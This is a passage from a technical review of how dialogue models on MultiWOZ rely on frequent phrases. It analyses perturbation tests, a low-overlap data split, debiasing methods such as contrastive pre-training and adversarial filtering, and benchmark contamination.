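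On bAbI, the dataset most like MultiWOZ, the rises in perplexity are also larger than they look. bAbI is a set of artificial conversations about booking restaurants. Before any edit, the recurrent network with an attention mechanism (which lets it look back at particular words in the history) has a perplexity of 1.06, so it gives each correct word a probability of about 94%. Deleting 30% of the words in the history raises the perplexity by 0.64, to 1.70, and lowers the probability to about 59%. For a ten-word reply, the chance of getting every word right drops from about 56% to 0.5%. The same deletion raises this network's perplexity by only 6% to 7% on two datasets of everyday conversation, where many different replies would be acceptable.

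Shuffling the order of the messages had an even larger effect on bAbI. It raised the perplexity of both recurrent networks by more than 40, but the transformer's by only 0.38. On MutualFriends, where two speakers try to find a mutual friend, removing everything but the last message raised the attention network's perplexity by 32, from 10.60. So the models use the history at least in part when the task requires it.

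The two studies also interpret a drop in performance in opposite ways. Sankar and colleagues deliberately destroy information, so they expect a good model's performance to drop and count it as a fault if it doesn't. Yang and colleagues treat a drop as a fault because their edits are meant to keep the request the same. If some of those edits did destroy the request, SimpleTOD's lower score on those messages would be a good result by Sankar and colleagues' standard.

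Zhou, Li and Li (2021) make the same distinction in *Learning from Perturbations*. Ordinary robustness training teaches a model to keep its reply when a change preserves the right answer. Their method instead rewards a model when damage to the dialogue history makes its reply less likely. On DailyDialog, one of the everyday-conversation datasets, this widened the average gap in perplexity between damaged and intact histories from 2.71 to 3.69, which they count as an improvement. A useful robustness test of MultiWOZ would include both kinds of edit and label each message with the kind used.

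### A split with fewer shared phrases

In the original division of MultiWOZ, the training and test data share 82.75% of their trigrams, according to Yang and colleagues. They made a new division that lowers the overlap to 51.2%, in four steps:

1. Collect all the trigrams in the training and test data together and drop those that occur fewer than ten times.
2. Mark the most frequent 70% of the remaining trigrams as "train" and the other 30% as "test".
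3. Put each example in the training set if most of its trigrams are marked "train", and in the test set if most are marked "test".
4. Put ties in the training set.

They then retrained every system on the new training set. SimpleTOD's F1 on the new test set was 15.57. They altered no text, so the requests all make sense, which is a clear advantage over the previous tests.

The drawback is that the new test set contains the least typical examples in the collection. If trigram counts followed Zipf's law exactly and the rarest trigram left after the first step occurred ten times, the trigrams marked "test" would occur only 10 to 14 times each. An example enters the test set only if most of its trigrams are marked "test." Rare trigrams tend to contain rare names. If a hotel comes up in only a dozen conversations, every trigram containing its name is rare, so conversations about it tend to end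 up in the test set instead of the training set, and the new split partly tests how models handle unfamiliar names.

"I need to" is frequent, so it would be marked "train", but it can still appear in a test example if most of the other phrases are rare. About half the trigrams overlap between the training and test sets, so a low score on this split doesn't show that the system lacked its usual cues.

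Yang and colleagues don't report the sizes of the new sets. They also don't report a score for a random split of the same sizes, which would show how much of the drop in score comes from having different training data. Nor do they specify what counts as one example. Elsewhere they create an example for every word of every reply. If they did so here, parts of one conversation could end up in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier.

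The preprint by Yang and colleagues includes a "Training F1" column, which the caption defines as F1 on the training set. SimpleTOD scores 12.78 there and 15.57 on the test set. If that is right, the system did worse on the conversations it was trained on than on new ones. Memorised phrases can't explain this, since they should help most on the training data. Instead, the system would have learned little from the new training set.

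The label may be a mistake, though. The three columns before it give F1 for restaurants, hotels and attractions, so the fourth would naturally be trains. SimpleTOD's four scores average 16.0, close to its overall 15.57. It would also be odd for a system to score 35.80 on unseen conversations in the original split but only 12.78 on a training set chosen for its common phrases. The preprint does discuss the column as training performance, so its authors read it that way at least when they wrote it. The published version omits the column and the discussion, but it also omits the scores for individual topics, perhaps only to save space.

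### Topics and datasets left out of training

Yang and colleagues next trained each system on three of MultiWOZ's main topics and tested it on the fourth. Comparing the results with 35.80 would be misleading, because some topics are harder than others even when the training data covers them. The new split gives a rough idea of how much harder:

| Topic | F1 on the new split | F1 with the topic left out of training |
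|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 20.64 | 14.46 |
| Attractions | 22.83 | 10.03 |
| Hotels | 7.78 | 3.36 |

The two columns come from different training and test sets, so they aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that hotels were difficult from the start, and that SimpleTOD keeps between 40% and 70% of its score on an unfamiliar topic. If the disputed column is about trains, the F1 for trains falls from 12.78 to 3.38.

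The set-up makes new topics harder. Yang and colleagues build the list of possible entities from the training topics and explain in a footnote that, for all the systems, they "ignore" any entity in the test topic that isn't on the list. This may mean that the systems can't produce those entities or that the scoring leaves them out. In the first case, no system can get a high score. If 30% of the entities in hotel replies also occur in other topics, a system that gets all of those right still has a recall of only 30%, so its F1 can't exceed about 46.

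Their own system can't work without such a list, but SimpleTOD and GLMP take names from the database and could in principle name a hotel that wasn't in their training data. SimpleTOD has another handicap if its placeholders include the topic, as "[restaurant_name]" does. If it is trained without hotels, its training data won't include the placeholder for a hotel's name, and nothing in a user's request would indicate the placeholder's form.

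Yang and colleagues attribute the poor scores on trains to the 2,462 train numbers that a system has to choose from. This is a reasonable explanation for trains, but it doesn't explain why SimpleTOD does just as badly on hotels, which have far fewer names.

Finally, they trained the systems on all of MultiWOZ and tested them on SMD, a set of conversations with an in-car assistant, and on SGD, the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset from which Qian and colleagues took their unseen names. SimpleTOD scored 13.41 on SMD and 5.75 on SGD. Both datasets include many names and services that fall outside MultiWOZ's Cambridge information-desk setting, and the rule about unlisted entities also applies to these scores.

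There are no scores for the same systems after training on SMD or SGD, so it isn't clear how much they lost by training on a different dataset. That comparison is needed because scores also depend on the dataset. GLMP's BLEU is higher on SMD, which it had never seen, than on MultiWOZ (11.45 against 6.22), probably because the replies in SMD are easier to match. The entities may also be easier or harder to match, so a drop from 35.80 to 13.41 combines a loss of skill with a difference in difficulty between the datasets.

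### Scores of current language models

Researchers still use MultiWOZ, mostly for state tracking. For example, *ESAinsTOD* (2026) uses it to test a dialogue model that learned several tasks from written instructions. These results are joint goal accuracy scores, so they can't be compared with the F1 scores above.

*GEM* (Zhu, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 65.19% on MultiWOZ 2.2, slightly above the best earlier system in its comparison, which scored 63.79%. SimpleTOD, from 2020, scored 53.6% on that version in tests by Qian and colleagues. GEM uses small networks trained on MultiWOZ to decide which slots a message fills, and a general language model to supply the values. The best language model that did both tasks itself scored 38.43% in the GEM comparison.

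An early version of ChatGPT did no better. *Hybrid Dialogue State Tracking for Persian Chatbots* (2025) cites a joint goal accuracy of 31.5% for it on MultiWOZ 2.1, without any examples in the prompt. TRADE, a much smaller 2019 model trained on MultiWOZ, scored about 45% on the same version.

TRADE was trained on MultiWOZ, so it also learned the annotators' habits, such as when to record a hotel that the system suggested. ChatGPT works from a prompt and has to guess them. Its low scores may partly reflect unfamiliarity with these conventions, which matters little in a booking assistant. The gap in scores therefore doesn't show that TRADE understands requests better than ChatGPT.

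Version 2.4's corrected labels raised TRADE's score considerably, so some of the remaining errors on version 2.2 must be labeling errors. Zhu and colleagues prefer version 2.2 because it allows comparison with earlier work, and they regard the later corrections as unrelated to their aims.

*Beyond More Context* (2025) uses version 2.4 to compare ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-v3.2 and others. It focuses on joint goal accuracy because average accuracy on individual slots is often close to its maximum. The language models in GEM, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have successors, so 38.43% is not a good estimate of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

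### Leaked test conversations

The language models may also have seen the test conversations in training, since MultiWOZ and its labels are public. The web text used to train language models probably includes some of MultiWOZ, but this is an inference from its availability, not a measurement of any particular model. By contrast, *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has private test labels.

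Leakage is common in other benchmarks. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites the report on Meta's Llama 2, which found that over 16% of the questions in MMLU, a popular exam-style test, were contaminated. It also cites controlled experiments in which even limited leakage raised scores considerably, with larger gains for larger models. Researchers need access to the training data to check for leakage directly, and a search for matching text can miss rephrased copies.

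A model can gain an advantage without seeing the test set. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) also counts exposure to test prompts and related data, such as the benchmark's training set, as leakage. A model trained on MultiWOZ's training conversations and their labels could have learned the annotators' conventions and how often Cambridge appears. It would then be wrong to call its score "zero-shot", which means without training on the task.

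*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) separates cases in which only the questions leaked from cases in which the answers leaked too. This distinction is useful for state tracking on MultiWOZ, because the conversations could circulate without their labels. It does not apply to reply generation, where the correct answer is the wizard's next message and any copy of the conversation therefore includes the answers.

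The low scores of prompted models are some evidence that they have not memorised the state labels wholesale. A model that had would reproduce the annotators' inconsistencies and score far above 38%. The prompted models could still have memorised some of the labels, or labels from a different version than the one in the test.

Comparing versions could show whether a model has been trained on the labels. Some labels in the older versions contain values that nobody in the conversation mentioned, and later versions correct them. Nothing in the conversation would lead a model to produce these wrong values, so if it produces them more often than chance would predict, it has probably been trained on the older labels.

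## Training methods that suppress frequent phrases

Altering test conversations can lower a score for several reasons at once, so a drop alone doesn't show whether the system relied on stock phrases. Debiasing changes the training and keeps the tests the same. Suppose a debiasing method makes a system rely less on "I need to". If the phrase was a shortcut, the system should lose points on the original test set, where the shortcut works, and gain points on conversations where it fails. If the phrase carried information that a clerk would also use, the system should lose points on both. If the system never used the phrase, its scores should hardly change.

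When Yang and colleagues combined two debiasing methods, the F1 of their own dialogue system fell from 36.74 to 30.98 on the original test set but rose from 11.33 to 29.89 on requests with paraphrased words. This pattern would be expected if the system had relied on a shortcut before debiasing. How much of the change comes from suppressing frequent phrases depends on what else the two methods do.

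### GPT-2 for the sentence, BERT for the names

Yang and colleagues train the system's two parts separately. GPT-2 takes the conversation and generates a reply with placeholders, such as "[restaurant_name]" in place of "Davinci Pizzeria". BERT then predicts the names. At each position in the reply, it takes the conversation and the reply so far, and predicts either an entity from a fixed list or the label NULL for words that aren't entities.

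The equations for BERT include no database lookup, so it apparently has to learn from the training conversations which hotels are cheap and which are in the north. It is therefore likely to learn links between phrases and names as well. Yang and colleagues debias only BERT. GPT-2 can still rely on stock phrases when it generates text, and BERT takes that text as input.

The undebiased version has the same two parts. Its BERT also gets extra pre-training on MultiWOZ by guessing hidden words. Yang and colleagues included this step so that the debiased versions wouldn't have an advantage just from seeing more MultiWOZ text. On the original test set, the undebiased version scores about a point higher than SimpleTOD.

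### Contrastive pre-training

The debiased versions replace the word-guessing exercise with a matching exercise. Yang and colleagues pair each input with a copy that lacks the top 10% of trigrams, ranked by frequency, mutual information or Jensen-Shannon divergence. BERT turns every input and every copy into a vector. For a batch of N inputs with vectors $z_i$ and copies with vectors $z_i^+$, the loss is

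$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j^+)/\tau}},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss is low when each input is much closer to its own copy than to the other copies.

For example, suppose a batch contains two messages, "I need to find a moderately priced hotel" and "I need to book a train to Ely", and τ is 0.1. If the hotel message has a similarity of 0.7 to its own copy and 0.6 to the copy of the train message, the fraction is $e^7/(e^7+e^6)\approx 0.73$ and the loss is 0.31. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.4, the loss falls below 0.01. Both messages contain "I need to" and neither copy does, so BERT can only find the right copy using other words, such as "hotel" and "train".

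The exercise also trains BERT to handle missing words in general, which should help when a program deletes or replaces words in the test conversations, even if BERT never used "I need to" as a cue. Removing randomly chosen trigrams instead would show how much of the gain comes from this, but Yang and colleagues don't report that test.

After 20 passes through the data, they train BERT to predict entities from the full conversations. Nothing in this step stops BERT from relearning the phrases. *DBR* (2025) describes a similar method for text classifiers, but it constrains the predictions directly by masking the shortcut words and aligning the model's output distributions.

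### Adversarial filtering

Yang and colleagues adapted their other method from the makers of WinoGrande. It removes training instances that a simple classifier finds easy:

1. Train 100 logistic regressions, each on a random 30% of the instances.
2. Have each one predict the answers for the other 70%.
3. Remove every instance that the classifiers predict correctly at least 75% of the time.
4. Repeat with the remaining instances until a round removes fewer than 500, or after 100 rounds.

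On average, 70 of the 100 classifiers make a prediction for each instance, so about 53 of them have to be right for the instance to be removed. Yang and colleagues then freeze BERT and train a new output layer on the instances that remain.

Common entities lose the most instances. "Centre" loses almost 5,000 in three rounds, and the distribution over the top ten becomes flatter. Yang and colleagues believe this discourages the model from using shortcuts that lead to common answers.

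An instance can also be easy because the user has said plainly what they want. If a user asks for somewhere "in the centre" and the wizard repeats the word, a simple classifier can learn the connection, and the filter will discard a good example. If five hotels fit a request, no classifier can predict which one the wizard chose, so the filter keeps the instance. The remaining data therefore contain a larger share of questions with no predictable answer.

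A 15-word reply with one name gives BERT 15 training instances, 14 of them with the answer NULL. Most of these NULL instances must be easy. If the filter treats them like any others, it will remove many of them, and the new output layer will be more likely to give an answer other than NULL. This could raise F1 considerably on unfamiliar conversations, where an uncertain model might otherwise answer NULL, without changing how the model uses stock phrases.

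### Scores with and without debiasing

The table shows F1 scores for four versions of the system. The contrastive version uses the divergence ranking, which performed best of the three rankings on altered tests.

| Test | No debiasing | Contrastive only | Filtering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 36.74 | 31.50 | 31.35 | 30.98 |
| Words paraphrased | 11.33 | 29.15 | 27.22 | 29.89 |
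| Words deleted | 12.67 | 28.13 | 26.51 | 29.28 |
| Sentences paraphrased | 15.01 | 28.95 | 26.04 | 29.20 |
| Sentence inserted | 16.47 | 23.96 | 21.30 | 28.69 |
| New split | 15.82 | 26.42 | 20.26 | 29.80 |
| Restaurants left out | 14.95 | 23.14 | 21.30 | 25.13 |
| Hotels left out | 5.80 | 18.01 | 15.26 | 23.86 |
| Attractions left out | 10.31 | 19.61 | 16.76 | 21.37 |
| Trains left out | 3.77 | 12.48 | 10.86 | 14.43 |
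| SMD | 13.57 | 21.80 | 20.44 | 23.79 |
| SGD | 6.06 | 11.23 | 9.73 | 11.41 |

The gains are far too large to be due to chance. On the new split, the combined version scores 14 points higher than the undebiased version, and the preprint reports standard deviations over five runs of less than half a point for both.

Yang and colleagues write that their debiased systems lose only 2 to 3 points of F1 and BLEU when the requests change. For F1, this matches the combined version, which loses between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The contrastive version in the table loses 7.5 points (from 31.50 to 23.96) when the program inserts a sentence. With the frequency ranking, it loses 12.3 points on the same test.

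Comparing the three rankings gives the best evidence that the choice of phrases matters. On all eleven altered tests, the divergence ranking beats mutual information, which beats plain frequency. Such a consistent order would be unlikely if removing any phrase worked equally well. The order is reversed on the original test set (31.50, 31.86 and 32.20), but those differences are small enough to be chance.

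The divergence ranking isn't a better list of stock phrases. In the invented example of 1,000 turns, it put "my aunt's birthday" and "train to Ely" above "I need to". The three lists probably also remove very different amounts of text. So the choice of phrases does seem to matter, but the results don't show that phrases like "I need to" are the harmful ones.

Oddly, the combined version gets a higher F1 on hotels when it has trained on no hotel conversations (23.86) than in the new split, where it has trained on some (22.59). The tests differ, but all five debiased versions in the preprint score higher on hotels without hotel training, while the undebiased version scores lower. BERT can name only entities from the training topics, so its correct answers without hotel training must be values that hotels share with those topics, such as areas and price ranges. The 18-point gain therefore can't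 come from learning to recommend hotels the system had never encountered.

The difference in BLEU is harder to explain. On requests with paraphrased words, the undebiased version scores 10.99 and the combined version 19.01. Debiasing changes only BERT, so GPT-2 should write the same sentences in both versions, and the names BERT fills in would have to account for the whole difference. That seems like a lot for a few words per reply, especially since GLMP loses over 23 points of F1 on the same test but less than one point of BLEU. Scoring GPT-2's sentences before BERT fills them in would show whether the versions differ in some way the paper doesn't describe.

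Yang and colleagues also suggest, only in the preprint, that the two methods work well together because the contrastive versions underfit the new split's training data and filtering corrects this. But in the column they cite, only the frequency version, at 9.65, scores clearly below the undebiased 14.49. The divergence version scores 15.64 and the combined version 15.72. If the column did measure performance on training data, the combined version's score there would also be about half its score on new conversations, which adds to the suspicion that the column is really about trains.

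### The loss on the original test set

The combined version loses 5.76 points on the original test set, or 16% of its score. Removing frequent phrases that carry useful information can't explain all of this loss, though Yang and colleagues suggest it is the main reason. The version with filtering alone removes no phrases and still loses 5.39 points.

If the contrastive versions do worse on this test, the phrases could be either shortcuts or useful information. These versions also replace the word-guessing exercise, which may have been useful training in itself, with the matching exercise. Using both exercises would have avoided this problem.

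The frequency version is the most relevant to the frequent-phrase ablation because it discourages roughly the same phrases that the ablation kept. It scores 32.20, or 88% of the score without debiasing, while SimpleTOD kept 96% of its score with only the frequent phrases. The comparison is rough because the systems differ and the debiased BERT can still read the phrases. But apparently a system can reach about 32 by concentrating on either the frequent phrases or the rest of the conversation, perhaps because the score depends little on what the user types.

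### Robust systems and unresponsive ones

The gains also may not mean that the combined version makes better use of the user's messages. It scores between 28.69 and 30.98 on the original test set and all four sets of altered requests, but a system that ignored those messages would score just as evenly, because the changes wouldn't affect its output. It could still get some entities right from the wizard's earlier turns, the reply GPT-2 has begun, and the skew towards common names.

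Random deletion is the most suspicious case. It must sometimes remove words such as "cheap" or "north", which should cause a system that reads requests to make more mistakes. The combined version loses 1.70 points.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) warns against treating such results as evidence of understanding. In earlier experiments it describes, fine-tuned models largely kept their accuracy on MultiNLI after researchers removed all the nouns or all the verbs, although people found many of the altered examples difficult or impossible to label. The eight large language models it tests show the same shortcut pattern on items they had not seen.

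There are reasons to doubt that Yang and colleagues' system ignores its users. The matching exercise trains BERT to tell messages apart by their content, and the filter leaves less benefit in guessing "centre". An easy, direct test would be to replace each user's messages with those from a random other conversation, as Elazar and colleagues did with premises, and score the system's replies against the original ones. The gains on reworded requests would be much more convincing if F1 fell sharply, but the robustness would be worthless if F1 stayed near 30.

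### Down-weighting what a biased model already solves

*Product of experts* is a common debiasing method for tasks such as natural language inference. It starts with a biased model that can use only the suspected shortcut, for example one that reads the hypothesis without the premise. While training the main model, researchers multiply the two models' probabilities for each label, rescale the products to sum to 1, and compute the loss from the result. At test time they use the main model alone.

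Suppose the biased model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the main model gives each label a third. If the right label is "contradiction", its combined probability is 0.9 and the loss is 0.11, compared with 1.10 for the main model alone, so the main model learns little from this example. If the right label is "entailment", its combined probability is 0.05 and the loss is 3.0, so the main model has to learn to counteract the cue.

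Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, compared this method with ordinary training and with their own, InterpoLL. A small model first learns the task in the ordinary way. InterpoLL treats the examples that it gets right as likely to contain shortcuts, and the ones it gets wrong as exceptions. During the main training, it mixes the vector of each shortcut example with that of a random exception that has the same label:

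$$z=(1-\lambda)\,f(x_{\text{shortcut}})+\lambda\,f(x_{\text{exception}}),$$

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. A contradiction with "not" in it might thus take on some features of a contradiction without negation.

The table shows BERT's average accuracy on inference (MultiNLI), fact verification (FEVER) and recognising paraphrased questions (QQP). The cue tests contain examples on which a familiar shortcut fails. The cue test for MultiNLI is HANS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words whether or not one entails the other.

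| Training | Ordinary test | Cue tests | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8 | 50.7 | 63.1 |
| Product of experts | 86.5 | 61.0 | 63.1 |
| InterpoLL | 87.4 | 67.1 | 68.9 |

Product of experts lowers the ordinary test score by 1.3 points and raises the cue-test score by 10.3, but it does not improve the score on the more general stress tests. This is better evidence about a cue than improvement on every test would be, because a method that made the model better overall should also have raised the stress-test score. InterpoLL raises both the cue-test and stress-test scores, so some of its gain is probably general. Yang and colleagues' gains are also general. Their combined version gains 12 points even when the program inserts a sentence, which presumably leaves every stock phrase in place.

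PAWS uses scrambled sentence pairs to test whether models trained on QQP rely on shared words. BERT gets 33.8% right with ordinary training, 51.3% with product of experts and 56.9% with InterpoLL. Random guessing between the two possible answers would get 50%, so product of experts seems to have taught the model to stop relying on shared words without teaching it much about what the pairs mean.

Korakakis and colleagues also tested mixup, an older technique that blends random pairs of examples and their labels. Mixup is not designed to find shortcuts, but it raises accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 69.3%, compared with 69.7% for product of experts and 75.6% for InterpoLL. It therefore achieves about half of InterpoLL's gain and nearly all of the gain from product of experts, which is a good reason to want a similar control for MultiWOZ.

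A method can also change a model's answers without removing the cue from its internal representations. Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily a small classifier can recover a cue from BERT's vectors, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. For word overlap, the score is 2.9 after ordinary training, 3.9 after product of experts and 2.7 after InterpoLL. Product of experts therefore makes the cue easier to recover than ordinary training does, even though the resulting model does better where the cue misleads. Yang and colleagues could similarly test whether a classifier can tell from BERT's vector that a message contained "I need to". Contrastive pre-training should make this difficult, and if it didn't, their explanation of the gains would be in doubt.

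*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports a smaller loss of accuracy on SNLI, from 89.30% to 89.10%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. Despite the paper's title, the method gives less weight to examples on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, rather than multiplying the models' predictions. Agreement is hard to interpret on its own, because even a perfect model agrees with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter is right. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in a table. If the two models' errors were unrelated, they would agree about 54% of the time with the higher figure and 44% with the lower. The 49.85% agreement under ordinary training is therefore evidence of reliance on hypothesis-only cues only if the lower figure is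 right.

### Selecting utterances in open-domain dialogue

*Less is More* applied a similar idea to chat models in 2023, but removed whole utterances instead of phrases. A classifier estimates whether an earlier utterance is still related to the reply after accounting for the latest utterance. The chat model BlenderBot then trains on the latest utterance and the earlier one that the classifier rates highest. To answer a new message, BlenderBot generates a candidate reply for each earlier utterance, and the classifier selects one of these replies.

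On ESConv, a set of emotional-support conversations, keeping only the utterances identified as causes of the reply raised MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text, from 0.09 with the full history to 0.33. Keeping the last two utterances instead gave 0.32, and keeping the latest one plus a random earlier one gave 0.29. By this measure, nearly all the benefit comes from shortening the history rather than from finding the utterances that caused the reply.

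Human judges compared replies in 100 conversations and significantly preferred the classifier's version to the last-two version for empathy, fluency and relevance. Part of this preference may arise because the classifier's version chose among several candidates and the simpler versions did not, although the researchers also found that this selection helps during training.

The researchers controlled for shortening more carefully in an earlier step of the study. When they replaced the words in every utterance that annotators had judged irrelevant with a neutral marker, BlenderBot's perplexity on human replies in ESConv rose from 12.16 to 25.00. Doing the same to the relevant utterances raised it only to 12.81. There was much more irrelevant text to replace, so this difference doesn't establish that the model relied heavily on irrelevant text. When the researchers replaced equal numbers of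 utterances, perplexity was 12.10 without the irrelevant ones. BlenderBot's own replies still changed more without the irrelevant utterances than without the relevant ones, so some concern remained.

### Rewriting examples

Researchers can also use a language model to write examples in which a cue no longer predicts the answer. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) finds suspect words with a variant of local mutual information, generates contrasting examples, and has several judges verify them. The new examples are mixed with changing samples of the original data so that the model doesn't lose what it learned earlier. Consistency on a difficult benchmark rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, with 88.4% accuracy on ordinary examples. Some of this improvement may come from the style of the new examples, as with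 the generated conversations that improved TripPy.

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) avoid retraining. A second model rewrites each test input so that the shortcut takes a different value, and the prediction is a weighted average over the versions. They prove that the best predictor that ignores the shortcut is an average of this kind. Its weights depend on the training distribution, which generally can't be worked out from the trained model and unlabeled test data, so their method chooses among several weightings. It performs nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut is balanced.

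For MultiWOZ, this would mean running the system trained without debiasing on "I need to", "I want to" and "I would like to" versions of each request and averaging BERT's probabilities for each entity. This system would not have used the matching exercise or filtering, so neither could explain a gain on new conversations. Averaging alone can improve results, so a fair comparison would also average over the same number of versions with some other part of the wording changed.
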